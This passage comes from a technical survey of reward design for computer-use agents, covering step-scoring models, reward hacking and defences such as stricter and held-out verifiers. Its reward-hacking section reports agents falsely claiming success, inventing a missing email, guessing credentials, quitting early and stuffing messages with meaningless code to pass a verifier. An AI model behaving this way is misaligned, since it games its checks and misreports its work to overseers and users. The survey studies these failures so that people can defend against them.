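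The choice of definition matters in training because changes in probability cancel out when the agent undoes its work, as in exact shaping, but correctness labels may not. With those labels, the agent could again gain reward by repeatedly opening the edit form and cancelling, unless the model marks the repetition as redundant.

### Where the scores come from

Developers can train the model on human labels. *GUI-Shepherd* (2025) used 52,000 interactions with human scores and GPT-4o explanations. Its step scores raised an agent's success rate on AndroidWorld by 7.7 points under PPO, more than outcome reward models did.

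Stronger models can supply labels more cheaply. *SeekJudge* (Wan, Zhang and colleagues, 2026) used about 20 human-labeled attempts to refine the instructions for a large model, which then helped label attempts at 10,905 tasks. *SeekJudge* trained a 9-billion-parameter model on the resulting labels.

Labels can also come from recordings. In *MagicGUI-RMS*, Li, Cao and colleagues (2026) built 72,000 labels without manual annotation by comparing agents' actions with recorded ones. They created further wrong examples by, for instance, replacing the instruction with a similar one that required different actions. GPT-4o then reviewed the verdicts of the model trained on these labels and chose between the agent's action and a corrected one. The agent trained on the chosen actions, and over two rounds the share of steps it got right rose from 74.1% to 78.6%.

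To estimate the change in probability directly, developers can restart the agent from each state and count how often it succeeds. *AgentRM* (2025) does this in text-based environments, then trains a model to predict the averages. According to the network-repair study, valuing every action in its 30 runs takes 114,520 restarted attempts and about 6,000 GPU-hours. The estimates are also noisy. With eight restarts from a state where the true chance of success is 40%, the typical error is about 17 points, far too large to detect the 2-point gain from clicking Edit.

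Many developers train no process reward model at all and simply prompt a general model, as in ClawGUI, PRO-CUA and Adaptive-Group Process Rewards.

### ClawGUI: adding a step score to the outcome

Tang, Lu and colleagues (2026), in *ClawGUI*, prompt a model with 72 billion parameters to judge whether each action contributes to the task. It receives the screenshots before and after the action and the full list of earlier actions. They add its score to the terminal reward:

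R = R_outcome + R_step

A 2-billion-parameter agent completed 14.5% of 117 phone tasks from the MobileWorld benchmark after training with the terminal reward alone, and 17.1% after training with both rewards. The paper attributes the gain to denser supervision, but the gain amounts to only three tasks. The run with the terminal reward alone also used a different training method, GRPO, while the run with step scores used GiGPO, which compares steps that reached the same screen. GiGPO might have improved the result even without step scores.

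### PRO-CUA: learning from states in failed attempts

PRO-CUA separates the slow work of operating live websites from the training itself. He, Yang and colleagues (2026), in *PRO-CUA*, repeat two stages ten times:

1. The current agent attempts 256 tasks on live websites, and the system records every state it reaches.
2. At each recorded state, the agent proposes several new actions. A process reward model gives each one a 1 or a 0, and GRPO compares the proposals.

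The agent never carries out these proposals, so no screenshot of the result exists. The model receives the current screenshot with a mark where the agent would click.

Suppose the agent types the right address for order 1042, clicks Cancel and reports that it is done. PRO-CUA returns to the completed form and samples, say, eight new actions. If three are clicks on Save and the scoring model marks only those as correct, each gets an advantage of +1.29 and the others get −0.77. The agent can therefore learn the correct action even though the original attempt failed. PRO-CUA keeps only attempts in which the agent reports an answer within the step limit, because an agent stuck on one page produces many nearly identical states.

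Both comparison methods could use only successful attempts. One imitated them, and the other rewarded proposed actions that matched those in a successful attempt. The table gives success rates in percent.

| Training | WebVoyager, 4B | Mind2Web-Live, 4B | Online-Mind2Web, 4B | WebVoyager, 8B | Mind2Web-Live, 8B | Online-Mind2Web, 8B |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 27.5 | 18.1 | 16.7 | 25.6 | 20.8 | 12.2 |
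| Imitating successes | 29.7 | 26.4 | 23.7 | 31.8 | 23.6 | 26.9 |
| Matching successes | 34.7 | 27.8 | 29.9 | 33.8 | 25.0 | 26.2 |
| PRO-CUA | 42.4 | 34.7 | 28.8 | 43.2 | 30.6 | 28.2 |

PRO-CUA did best in five of the six comparisons. Its lead was largest on WebVoyager, which most resembles the training tasks.

Most of the full method's advantage seems to come from its extra training states, many of them from failed attempts. In a further experiment, He and colleagues trained the smaller agent only on states from successful attempts. It scored 34.7% on WebVoyager with the matching reward and about 37% with a process reward model, compared with 42.4% for the full method. None of these comparisons used reinforcement learning with a terminal reward, so they don't show whether step scores are better than a plain success signal.

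### Adaptive groups: adding step scores to the advantage

Shang, Liu and colleagues (2026) did make that comparison in *Adaptive-Group Process Rewards for GUI Agents*. After an attempt ends, their method uses a 27-billion-parameter model to group the steps that serve the same subgoal. The groups are based on what the agent did, so an unusual route doesn't count as a missed milestone.

The model labels each action by whether it had its immediate effect and how it contributed to the subgoal. A fixed table turns the two labels into a score. If the action had its full effect, the score is 1 for a decisive step, 0.8 for an efficient useful one, 0.6 for an inefficient useful one, 0.4 for exploration, 0.2 for a redundant step and 0 for a harmful one. The model scores each group of actions in the same way, then revises the group scores in light of the whole attempt. The process reward is the action's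 score multiplied by its group's score.

An attempt at order 1042 that ends with Cancel might receive these scores:

| Action | Group | Action score | Group score | Process reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Opens the order list | Find the order | 0.8 | 0.8 | 0.64 |
| Clicks the matching row | Find the order | 1.0 | 0.8 | 0.80 |
| Types the new address | Change the address | 0.8 | 0.4 | 0.32 |
| Clicks Cancel | Change the address | 0 | 0.4 | 0 |

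The group score of 0.4 depends on the model rating the address change as partly done. If the model rates it as a failure, the group gets 0, and typing the right address earns no more reward than clicking Cancel.

To train the agent, Shang and colleagues normalize the outcomes and the process rewards separately, then add them:

A = A_outcome + 0.5 · A_process

If one of eight attempts succeeds, each failed attempt has an outcome advantage of −0.38. A step whose process reward is one standard deviation above the group's average then gets −0.38 + 0.5, or +0.12, so training encourages a good step even in a failed attempt. The successful attempt has an outcome advantage of +2.65, so large that training still strongly encourages its pointless steps. When all eight attempts fail, only the process term remains.

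They trained UI-TARS-1.5-7B on three OSWorld applications. The success rates below, in percent, are averages over three runs.

| Training | Chrome | Impress (slides) | Calc (spreadsheets) | Overall |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 28.2 | 32.1 | 7.6 | 22.6 |
| GRPO with outcomes only | 37.0 | 41.6 | 12.8 | 30.4 |
| Outcomes and SeekJudge's step scores | 38.3 | 41.1 | 14.9 | 31.4 |
| Outcomes and adaptive-group scores | 43.4 | 43.3 | 17.0 | 34.5 |

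The adaptive-group scores added 4.1 points to outcome-only training. The percentages are consistent with about 140 tasks, so the gain is about six tasks. SeekJudge's scores, combined with outcomes in the same way, added only 1 point, which suggests that the benefit depends heavily on the quality of the scores. The agents were trained and tested on the same three applications, so the gain may not carry over to unfamiliar software.

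### Ranking steps or ranking attempts?

Other results are less favorable to giving each step its own score. Wan and colleagues compared two ways of using SeekJudge. Their standard method averages an attempt's step scores and adds the average to its overall reward, so every step still gets the same advantage. On slide-editing tasks, this raised one agent's test success from 33.6% to 38.8%. Repeated runs of the same training typically differed by about 2 points, so the gain is probably real.

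Wan and colleagues then added each step's score to its reward. Across two agents and three applications, the effect on test success ranged from a loss of 10.0 points to a gain of 10.3. Average success fell by 3.4 points for one agent and barely changed for the other. Scores too noisy to rank individual steps can apparently still help rank whole attempts, because some of the errors cancel when the scores are averaged.

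In ADMIRE's comparison, a process reward also did worse on AndroidWorld than a terminal reward alone, whereas *GUI-Shepherd* and Shang and colleagues found gains. These experiments used different models, prompts and ways of combining the rewards, so it is hard to say which difference matters most.

### How accurate are the scores?

*CUARewardBench* has 346 labeled steps from attempts at OSWorld tasks, 182 good and 164 bad. Lin and colleagues chose good steps that were important but not obvious, and bad ones that looked reasonable. They largely left out redundant steps, which were hard to identify reliably. In their original tests, the best single model judged 67.9% of steps correctly, compared with the 53% it would have gotten by calling every step good. The best accuracy for whole attempts was 82.0%.

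Shang and colleagues later tested newer models with two of the benchmark's prompts. One prompt includes the attempt only up to the screen after the step being scored, and the other includes the whole attempt.

| Model | Evidence | Good steps accepted | Bad steps caught | Accuracy |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-5 | Up to the step | 92.3% | 61.6% | 77.7% |
| GPT-5 | Whole attempt | 64.8% | 86.0% | 74.9% |
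| Qwen3.6-27B | Up to the step | 95.1% | 36.6% | 67.3% |
| Qwen3.6-27B | Whole attempt | 69.8% | 72.0% | 70.8% |
| Qwen3.6-27B, adaptive groups | Whole attempt, by subgoal | 87.8% | 73.9% | 81.3% |

Scores are much worse on CUAStepBench, which Wan and colleagues built from 278 attempts in 177 applications. People labeled all 5,634 steps and found only about 500 errors. A model that never reported an error would be right 91% of the time, so the benchmark uses the F1 score for finding errors, which combines precision and recall. The best F1 in the original tests was 45.7%. The adaptive-group method reached 39.9%. It found 57% of the errors, but about 7 in 10 of the steps it flagged were correct. Wan and colleagues deliberately kept attempts that are hard to judge, so error detection may be better on ordinary ones.

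MagicGUI-RMS correctly judged 93.6% of the easy cases in its own test set, 96.1% of the moderate ones and 68.0% of the hard ones. The hard cases are plausible actions that don't match the recording, and GPT-4o judged 33.5% of them correctly. The same automatic procedure labeled the training and test data, so these figures may overstate how well MagicGUI-RMS would agree with people.

People don't always agree about steps either. In *AgentProcessBench* (2026), two experts independently labeled each step of agents that use tools such as web search. They agreed on 89.1% of steps, for a κ of 0.767. Three models agreed with the final human labels on only 67% to 72% of steps, so models have a lot of room to improve, at least on tool use. GUI steps may be harder to label consistently. Rosset and colleagues found that the Universal Verifier agreed with people less on process than on outcome, and attributed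 this to process being more subjective. For CUAStepBench, the same annotator checked every label twice, which catches slips but doesn't measure agreement between people.

### What does it cost to score every step?

A 50-step attempt needs 50 scores if a model judges every step, but only one if it judges the final outcome. In ADMIRE's comparison, having GPT-4o judge each step more than doubled the training time. When Shang and colleagues made the agent wait for its scores, their system collected 60.3 attempts per hour instead of 92.3.

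Running the scoring alongside other work avoids most of the delay. Scoring in the background while the agent started its next attempt brought the rate back up to 87.9 per hour. Wan and colleagues run part of the judging while the software responds to the agent's actions, which cut the overhead from 18.3 to 7.9 seconds per round of interaction. Both groups measured these savings in actual training runs. The scoring model uses as much computation as before, but the agent spends less time waiting for it.

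### Credit for plausible but useless steps

A step can look right on the current screen without advancing the user's task. In an example from Li and colleagues, a user wants cinema tickets for a particular date, and the agent clicks "Confirm Seat Selection" for a screening on another day. Their specialized model accepted the click because it suited the screen, but GPT-4o detected the wrong date. Across the test set, though, adding GPT-4o's review raised accuracy on hard cases only from 66.7% to 68.0%.

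Waiting for later steps before judging a step is a more promising remedy. If a search for 1042 also lists order 10421, clicking the wrong row may look fine until the next page opens. Qwen3.6-27B caught about twice as many bad steps when it saw the whole attempt as when it saw only the evidence up to that step. It also rejected many more good steps, partly because the prompt for whole attempts is stricter. Dividing the attempt into subgoals recovered most of those good steps. Shang and colleagues tested the complete method in training, but tested the benefit of using subgoals only on labeled steps.

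PRO-CUA can't use this remedy, because its proposed actions have no later steps. Its agents improved anyway, but the process reward model was their only source of reward during training. If that model consistently scores a useless click highly, no terminal reward corrects the mistake, and the agent can learn to repeat it.

### Blind spots shared with the agent

A process reward model may approve an agent's wrong step if both lack information about where an application keeps a setting. Shang and colleagues examined 63 of their model's errors and attributed 41% to missing knowledge of the application. In one, the model treated Chrome's password manager as the place to complete a task that required the cookie settings. Another 22% came from misreading the screen, such as treating an email from 3/1/2024 as newer than one from 12/1/2024.

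He and colleagues argue that training can tolerate such errors because GRPO compares several actions and its updates combine many judgments. In their experiments, agents trained with a lenient 4-billion-parameter model, whose rewards averaged above 0.7, performed about as well as agents trained with GPT-5-mini, whose rewards averaged about 0.5. This supports only part of the argument, because subtracting the group's mean reward removes leniency toward every action but not a consistent bias toward the wrong menu.

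Lin and colleagues suggest scoring a step only when several judges agree. With three judges, about 83% of verdicts were right, but only about 45% of steps received one. Nobody has tested this in training, and judges with the same gap in their knowledge could still agree on a wrong answer.

Supplying the missing knowledge had a much larger effect in MagicGUI-RMS, where explicit information about how to operate the apps raised the specialized model's accuracy on hard cases from 66.7% to 96.1%. This result was also measured on labeled steps, not by training an agent. To address misread screens, *GUI-PRA* (2025) has the model inspect relevant parts of the interface before it scores a step. Agents that used it scored an average of 5.0 points higher on AndroidWorld and 6.5 points higher on MobileMiniWob++ than agents that used standard process reward models.

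PRO-CUA comes closest to testing directly for shared blind spots. It compares two process reward models, one the same 4-billion-parameter model that the agent started from and the other GPT-5-mini. The resulting agents ended up within 0.2 points of each other. But the comparison used only states from successful attempts, in which the agent knew enough to finish the task. Shared blind spots would do more harm on tasks that the agent fails.

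## How do agents exploit their rewards?

Reward hacking means raising the measured reward without doing the intended task, or in a way that undermines it. Training reinforces whatever earns reward, so this can happen without any intent to cheat.

Every reward makes some mistakes. They lead to hacking when the agent can bring them about by behaving in a particular way.

### Random errors and exploitable errors

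Suppose a verifier's mistakes depend only on whether the attempt succeeded, and not on anything else the agent did. Let c be 1 for a successful attempt and 0 for a failed one, and let FPR and FNR be the false positive and false negative rates. A failed attempt then earns a reward of 1 with probability FPR, and a successful one earns it with probability 1 − FNR. One formula covers both cases:

E[R] = FPR + (1 − FPR − FNR) · c

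The factor in front of c is the expected reward for success minus the expected reward for failure. It is positive as long as the two error rates add up to less than one. The original WebVoyager judge had measured error rates of 0.45 on failures and 0.24 on successes, so a success receives an average reward of 0.76 and a failure 0.45. With rates of 0.6 and 0.5, the factor would be −0.1, and training would favor failure.

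A narrow gap still slows learning. If half of all attempts succeed, the WebVoyager judge's verdicts correlate at about 0.32 with the true outcomes. GRPO's average update is then about 0.32 times as large as with an exact reward, but just as noisy. Averaging out the noise therefore takes about ten times as many attempts (1/0.32²).

*Reinforcement Learning for Computer-Use Agents with Autonomous Evaluation* (2026) proposes modeling a judge's errors and correcting the reward for them. Solving the formula above for c gives one such correction, (R − FPR) / (1 − FPR − FNR), which averages 1 for successes and 0 for failures. This correction would make no difference in GRPO, which already subtracts the group's mean reward and divides by the standard deviation. It also assumes that the judge's error rates stay the same whatever the agent does.

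That assumption fails when a particular behavior triggers the mistakes. Suppose a judge accepts 90% of real successes at the order-1042 task and 5% of ordinary failures, but 80% of failures that end with the message "The new address has been saved". An agent that succeeds 40% of the time and never makes the false claim earns 0.4 × 0.9 + 0.6 × 0.05, or 0.39 on average. If it adds the claim to every failure, it earns 0.84. An agent that never makes the false claim would earn less, about 0.82, even if it succeeded 90% of the time.

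A test before training could easily miss this problem. If the untrained agent makes the false claim in one failure out of twenty, the judge's false positive rate is about 9%, which looks safe. Once the agent has learned to make the claim in every failure, the rate is 80%. A success then earns only 0.1 more than a failure, so the agent gains little from doing the task.

### Three controlled experiments, none with a GUI

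To measure reward hacking, researchers need to know the true reward as well as the one used in training. Three studies from 2026 used setups where both were known, but their models wrote answers to questions instead of operating GUIs. The results are therefore evidence about how hacking develops, not about how often it happens in GUI training.

Moya, Thornley and Lin (2026), in *Verifier Errors in RLVR*, worked out when training on a flawed verifier makes a model worse. (RLVR stands for reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards, which come from automatic checks.) Their verifier accepts every correct answer and also some wrong ones, which they call hacks. Let p be the share of answers it accepts and q the share of accepted answers that are hacks. The share of correct answers is then p(1 − q), and it falls whenever:

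p · dq/dt > (1 − q) · dp/dt

The left side is the loss of correct answers as hacks replace them, and the right side is the gain in correct answers as the verifier accepts more answers. For example, if acceptance rises from 60% to 80% while the share of accepted answers that are hacks rises from one half to three quarters, the share of correct answers falls from 30% to 20%, even though the average reward rises throughout.

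Under an idealized version of training with exact, continuous updates, the hacked share grows when:

(s_H − s_G) · (s_G − s_N) + q‖s_H − s_G‖² > 0

Here s_G, s_H and s_N are the directions of parameter change that make correct, hacked and rejected answers more likely, respectively. The second term is never negative and increases with q, so hacks that are already common tend to become more common. The first term is positive when the change that turns rejected answers into correct ones also favors hacks over correct answers. In the order-1042 task, this could happen if rejected attempts rarely end with a clear report, correct ones often do, and false claims of success always do. As the agent learned to report clearly, it would also make false claims more often.

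Moya and colleagues then trained a small language model to replace the digits in a sequence according to given rules. The verifier checked only the last two digits, and each prompt contained a hint in which the last two digits were right but earlier ones were wrong. After 20 rounds of GRPO, the verifier accepted 99.4% of the model's answers to test prompts, but only 2.2% were correct. The researchers designed the experiment to produce hacking: the hint supplied the shortcut, and 30% of the earlier supervised examples had used it. In a simpler simulation, the change in correctness depended on the starting share of hacks among accepted answers. Correctness rose along with the reward when that share was 10%, rose and then fell at 30%, and fell from the start at 50%.

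*Optimistic Verifiers Get Hacked* (Arunkumar, Gandhudi et al., 2026) compares an exact reward with several flawed ones. A 4-billion-parameter model had to explain why a security policy allowed or blocked an action. Ten features, such as the tool and the user's role, described each action, and a good explanation cites only those that determined the decision. Because the policies are programs, the team could compute an exact score for every explanation. The model scored 0.731 before training. Where the table gives two values, they come from two runs.

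| Reward used in training | True score afterward | Features cited, early → late in training |
|---|---|---|
| Exact score | 0.838, 0.905 | 5.3 → 3.9, 4.0 → 3.8 |
| Language model as judge | 0.865 | 5.3 → 4.2 |
| Random errors on 5% of features | 0.821 | 4.7 → 3.8 |
| Random errors on 15% of features | 0.678, 0.648 | 5.8 → 4.3, 3.9 → 4.5 |
| Random errors on 30% of features | 0.641 | 5.1 → 4.5 |
| Only whether the decision is right | 0.714 | 6.2 → 4.6 |
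| Whether the cited features include the relevant ones | 0.692 | 6.1 → 7.4 |
| Whether the cited features are enough to settle the decision | 0.667, 0.639 | 6.0 → 7.5, 5.1 → 8.6 |

The rewards in the last two rows don't penalize irrelevant features, so the model learned to pad its explanations. In one case, it cited eight features when three determined the decision. The reward for the right decision failed because nearly every answer earned it. As a result, 137 of the 150 training steps had tied groups, and the model learned nothing from them.

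At a rate of 15% per feature, random errors affected about 80% of the explanations and lowered the true score about as much as padding did, but they were much easier to notice. With random errors on 30% of features, the training reward ended at 0.46, lower than the true score. In the first run with padding, the flawed reward was 0.94 on new policies while the true score was 0.667, so a developer who watched only the reward would have thought training was going well.

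Arunkumar and colleagues also estimated that verifiers that scored answers too generously did about 2.3 times as much harm as those that scored them too harshly (95% interval 1.7 to 7.3). This comparison holds constant how often a verifier ranks the worse of two answers higher. When the team repeated the experiment with other software and models, the reward that checked only for sufficient features still lowered the true score in all ten runs, but by 0.02 to 0.10 instead of 0.22. They couldn't explain the difference. One model was barely affected unless they gave it more supervised training first, which suggests that a model has to be fairly competent to exploit this flaw.

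Mahmoud, Rezaei and colleagues (2026) used more realistic tasks in *Reward Hacking in Rubric-Based Reinforcement Learning*. They trained a 7-billion-parameter model to answer medical and science questions, with a judge that checked each answer against a list of criteria. Some runs used a weak judge, GPT-4o-mini, and others used a stronger one, GPT-OSS-120B. A panel of three frontier models that played no part in training scored the same answers. Every 25 training steps, the team counted the criteria that the training judge had newly accepted and how many of these all three panel models rejected.

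| Training judge | Subject | Share of all criteria wrongly accepted before training | New credits the panel rejected |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-4o-mini | Medicine | 10.3% | Rose from 39% to 65% |
| GPT-4o-mini | Science | 19.8% | Rose from 63% to 75% |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Medicine | 4.8% | 15–21%, no upward trend |
| GPT-OSS-120B | Science | 5.5% | 19–28%, no upward trend |

The last two columns measure different things, since one is a share of all the criteria judged and the other a share of new credits only. Still, the weak judge's errors became more concentrated in what the model was learning, which wouldn't happen if they were random. The weak judge made about seven times as many wrong acceptances as the strong one, but the types of error were similar. The most common was accepting an answer that met only one part of a two-part criterion. A GUI judge would make this mistake if it gave full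 credit for "enters the new address and saves it" to an agent that had only typed the address.

### What computer-use agents have done

The most obvious way to exploit a judge that reads the agent's own account is to falsely claim success. *OSReward* (2026) tested a wide range of judges on attempts from four platforms and found that their main failure was accepting incomplete tasks. The judges based their verdicts more on the agent's text than on the screen. On the hardest attempts, they did little better than chance.

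An agent may be rewarded for a false claim without trying to exploit the judge. *Maintaining Benchmarks Against Increasingly Capable Agents* (2026) describes an agent that had to find an artwork's place in an online list. It retrieved only the page's introduction, but stated that the artwork was number 17, added a gallery number and passed. The paper counts this as a verifier error, not reward hacking, because nothing showed that the agent was targeting a weakness in the grading. The distinction matters for judging the agent's character, but it makes little difference to training, which would reinforce the invented answer either way.

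Impossible tasks can encourage agents to make up answers. *Occamy-1.0* (2026), a report on an agent for office work, found that some synthetic training tasks required image understanding when no working image tool was available, so plausible made-up answers could earn a reward. In a later audit of 4,352 attempts, the team confirmed four cases of reward hacking, all on the same task. They blame defects in the tasks and the evaluation more than any strategy by the model.

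Anthropic's April 2026 system card for Claude Mythos Preview describes a direct test for this behavior. The model is given GUI tasks that can't be done as requested, such as forwarding an email that doesn't exist. It should report the problem, but sometimes a model writes the missing email itself and forwards it. Claude Mythos Preview used such workarounds less often than earlier models. *Reward Hacking*, an outside summary of the card, gives rates of 13.3% for Claude Mythos Preview and 24.0% for Claude Opus 4.6.

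During training, Claude Mythos Preview also sometimes retried a failed action hundreds of times, despite mounting evidence that it couldn't work. It is unclear from the card whether these retries earned any reward. *Lean4AgenticRL* provides a clearer case of futile steps being rewarded. Wang, Friedland and colleagues (2026) rewarded command-line coding agents for each completed stage, with a language model judging some requirements. If a stage called for repeated attempts to fix a problem, an agent could satisfy the judge by running the same test several times without changing anything.

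Agents can also stop too early. *GUI Exploration Lab* (2025) trained agents to navigate between screens. Early in one run, the reward rose quickly while the attempts became much shorter, because the agent had learned to choose the "complete" action too soon. *MobileGUI-RL* reports that agents with sparse rewards often give up on difficult tasks. This isn't always reward hacking, because if every failure earns zero, an agent gains nothing by failing sooner unless each step is penalized. The web-form agent that clicked submit immediately did so to avoid such penalties.

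Sometimes an agent completes the task in a way it shouldn't. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 reports that some computer-use training environments accidentally rewarded guessing credentials. The behavior spread to environments outside the training. A database check for order 1042 would miss this too, because if the agent were logged out and guessed the administrator's password, the new address would still be correct.

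The case most like the controlled experiments comes from *Gaia2* (Froger, Andrews and colleagues, 2026), a benchmark in which agents manage simulated phone apps through tool calls rather than the screen. *Gaia2* used its verifier as the reward in reinforcement learning. The verifier compares the agent's changes to the apps with a reference solution and uses a language model to judge free text. On search tasks, the only change to check is the agent's final message to the user. The agent learned to fill that message with increasingly complex code that conveyed nothing useful, and the language model accepted it. The final verifier had 99% precision on 450 hand-labeled attempts, but that test covers only the behavior that appeared in those attempts.

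### Are dense rewards exploited more than terminal ones?

Hu and colleagues warn that overly dense rewards lead to reward hacking. One reason to expect this is that a dense reward gives the agent more chances to benefit from the reward model's mistakes. If the model wrongly rewards 1% of useless steps at random, an agent that takes 50 useless steps has a 39% chance of being rewarded at least once. The agent can also earn a reward without making the whole task look finished, and it may be able to collect the same reward repeatedly, as in the loop of opening and closing the edit form.

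But a false positive in the terminal reward usually earns the agent more. In the earlier example with four milestones, faking one milestone earns 0.1, while faking completion earns 1. Many of the documented cases also involve a judgment of the finished work. The Gaia2 agent exploited a check on its final message, and the digit model a single pass/fail check.

*Lean4AgenticRL* provides the most direct evidence that agents exploit dense rewards. When Wang and colleagues removed their protection against repetitive commands, the agent ran 66.8% more of them than before training. It solved 49.4% of the tasks on SWE-bench Verified, a benchmark of software fixes, compared with 56.0% with the protection and 44.0% before training. With a terminal reward alone, performance rose for 15 training steps but was back near its starting level by step 20. An exploited dense reward can therefore be more useful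 than a terminal reward from which the agent learns little.

The results of Arunkumar and colleagues also suggest that accuracy matters more than detail. Training on their exact score for the cited features raised the true score by 0.14. Slightly inaccurate scores for the same features raised it too, but the least accurate ones lowered it. But all of these rewards came at the end of an answer, so the experiment didn't test rewards at every step. Settling the question would require comparing terminal and dense rewards of equal accuracy on the same GUI agent, which none of these studies did.

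### Which defenses work against which failures?

Some exploits disappear when developers fix the task or the software. Anthropic audited all its computer-use training environments and, for later runs, removed those that rewarded credential guessing. *GUI Exploration Lab* dealt with early stopping by limiting training mostly to the click action. Attempts then stayed at a steady length, and the reward rose more gradually. This worked for navigation, but a general-purpose agent also has to learn when to stop.

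**Stricter acceptance** helps against false claims of success. Arunkumar and colleagues found that generous verifiers do more harm than harsh ones with the same amount of ranking error, and recommend erring on the harsh side. In Mahmoud and colleagues' study, the more accurate judge kept the share of wrong credits from growing. Requiring several yes votes from one model, as ZeroGUI does, is less reliable, because a false claim that fools the model once is likely to fool it again. A check aimed at the exploit can work better. Froger and colleagues added a general check on the style of the agent's text, which stopped the code-filled messages and prevented further hacking in their follow-up experiments.

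A stricter verifier rejects more real successes, which leaves the agent with less to learn from. Arunkumar and colleagues cite an experiment on school mathematics in which random false negatives did more damage than random false positives. Strictness also can't make up for missing criteria. Mahmoud and colleagues found that, even with the strong judge, judges that used the list of criteria preferred the trained model's answers, while judges without the list preferred the original model's. The trained model's answers had become more complete but less accurate and concise, and the criteria mostly rewarded completeness.

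**Retraining the judge on the agent's own attempts** addresses exploits that appear only during training. WebRL did this with its outcome reward model, but its success doesn't show how much hacking the retraining prevented. *OSReward* trained its own judges with a reinforcement learning stage aimed at reducing false successes. These judges matched commercial ones at a small fraction of the cost of frontier models and remained less biased on benchmarks they hadn't trained on. This is evidence that their verdicts are better, but it doesn't yet show that agents trained with them hack less.

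Moya and colleagues tested a related method that corrects the agent's training and leaves the verifier unchanged. They audit accepted answers to find hacks, then update the model to make those hacks less likely, removing any part of the update that would slow the growth in acceptance. Every accepted answer is either correct or a hack, so if hacks fall without slowing that growth, correct answers must rise. In the digit task, the method raised correctness from 2.2% to 97.2% when the team audited every accepted answer, and to 95.2% when they audited about a quarter. For GUI agents, the audit could be a database check or a human review of a sample of accepted attempts. The method's guarantee requires audits that cover all the hacks the model produces, which is much harder with varied GUI tasks than with one known shortcut.

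**Penalty-only terms** work well against futile steps that a program can recognize. Wang and colleagues penalize steps that match patterns such as repeated commands and commands that do nothing. Other steps get no bonus, so the agent can't earn any reward from this check. With the penalty, they saw almost none of these patterns. A GUI version could penalize clicks that repeatedly leave the screen unchanged, though it would need an exception for slow pages.

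Penalties can still create bad incentives. An agent that rarely succeeds can easily avoid penalties for bad steps by doing less. *MobileGUI-RL* instead penalizes agents for quitting an unfinished task early, and the penalty shrinks the longer they continue. An agent that is likely to fail can then reduce its penalty by clicking around until time runs out. Stopping early is correct when a task is impossible, so the penalty should exclude such tasks.

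**A held-out verifier**, which scores attempts but never supplies the reward, can reveal hacking that doesn't show in the training data. Moya and colleagues prove that a monitor with only the attempts and the training verifier's verdicts can't reliably detect when that verifier has accepted a wrong answer, because the record would be the same if the answer were right. The proof assumes that the monitor has no other information about what counts as correct. A person who knows that Cancel discards the address can supply that information, as can a program that can read the database.

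In the medical runs by Mahmoud and colleagues, the model trained with the weak judge peaked on a separate health benchmark at step 200 and lost a quarter of its gain by step 450. Its training reward kept rising, so only an outside measure showed when to stop. The team also found a warning sign that takes fewer resources to measure: how much the model's answers changed when it could read the criteria. This change correlated closely with the panel's scores in all four main runs, but the correlation is not guaranteed to hold in others.

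A held-out verifier is useful only if it can catch errors that the training verifier misses. For order 1042, a second model reading the same screenshots might accept the same false claim, while a database query would show that it is false. Anthropic's experience also supports using outside testers. The company reports that external evaluators, rather than internal tests, caught several recent incidents, including one in which a model read files outside its test environment.

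## How do designers weigh the terminal and dense parts?

The weight λ sets how much progress counts relative to completing the task. If λ is too high, an agent can get more reward by stopping at a safe point than by trying to finish. If λ is zero, all failed attempts get the same reward.

### When stopping short pays better

Suppose an attempt earns 1 for success plus λ times its progress at the end, and a completed task counts as progress of 1. On the order-1042 task, a bold policy tries to save the new address. It succeeds with probability 0.2 and otherwise ends with no progress. A timid policy always types the address and stops without saving, which leaves it at 0.75. Their expected rewards are:

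Bold: 0.2(1 + λ)

Timid: 0.75λ

The timid policy earns more when 0.75λ > 0.2 + 0.2λ, or when λ exceeds about 0.36. Training would then favor an agent that never changes an address.

If the bold policy succeeds with probability p and the timid one stops at progress m, the threshold for λ is p/(m − p). At a success rate of 2%, it falls from 0.36 to about 0.03. Even a small λ can therefore make stopping short earn more reward on tasks that agents rarely complete, which are the tasks where they most need help.

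### Why a small λ may not be enough in GRPO

When every attempt in a GRPO group fails, attempt i earns only λΦᵢ, where Φᵢ is its final progress. The group's mean and standard deviation both contain the same factor λ, so it cancels:

Âᵢ = (λΦᵢ − λΦ_mean) / (λσ_Φ) = (Φᵢ − Φ_mean) / σ_Φ

When all four attempts in a group fail, progress alone determines their advantages. Final progress of 0.75, 0.25, 0 and 0 gives advantages of +1.63, 0, −0.82 and −0.82, whether λ is 1 or 0.01.

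This can push training the wrong way even when λ is far below the threshold. In a group of four bold and four timid attempts with λ at 0.01, the bold policy has a much higher expected reward, at 0.202 against 0.0075. But in 41% of such groups all four bold attempts fail, and each gets an advantage of −1. When exactly one succeeds, the four bold attempts average about +0.37. Over all groups, a bold attempt's average advantage is −0.15, so the agent becomes more timid.

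Larger groups reduce the problem because more of them contain at least one success. With eight bold and eight timid attempts, bold attempts average +0.12. Leaving out the division by the standard deviation also works. In the group of eight, bold attempts then average +0.10, and λ again has the effect its designer intended.

### Ways to combine the two parts

The simplest method is a weighted sum whose weights stay fixed throughout training. *HalluClear* (2026), which trains GUI agents to hallucinate less, adds a format reward to an action reward in this way. When the second term measures progress, a fixed sum helps keep failed attempts in a group from all receiving the same reward, but the agent can exploit that term if its weight, λ, is too high.

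Designers can also shrink λ during training so that the final reward is closer to the true goal. But halving λ changes nothing in a group without a success, which may be why removing ADMIRE's decay made so little difference. Setting λ to zero does change such groups, because the failures then all get the same reward.

Another option is to give the dense reward only to failed attempts, which was the part of ADMIRE's design that helped most. Every success then earns the same reward, so an agent that opens order 1042 by typing its URL loses no reward by skipping the search. The threshold for λ drops from 0.36 to 0.27 because the bold policy no longer gets the progress bonus when it succeeds.

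If designers give the extra reward only after success, an agent that fakes a milestone gets nothing unless it also completes the task. MobileRL's shortest-path adjustment works this way. This approach can't help when every attempt fails, and it can still make an agent less reliable. For example, if a fast success earns 1 and a slow one 0.5, an agent that succeeds quickly 60% of the time outscores one that always succeeds slowly.

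The last method normalizes the two rewards separately and adds the resulting advantages, as in Adaptive-Group Process Rewards. *GUI-C²* (2026), which locates screen elements in stages, uses a related design. It computes separate advantages from the extra rewards for each refinement stage, applies them to the text the model wrote at that stage, and keeps those rewards out of the reward for the final click.

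Normalizing the two rewards separately stops the one with the larger spread from dominating the other, and the weight still has an effect when all attempts fail. In the group of four bold and four timid attempts, training favors the bold ones when the weight on the progress advantage is below about 0.37.

### Four rewards compared on travel planning

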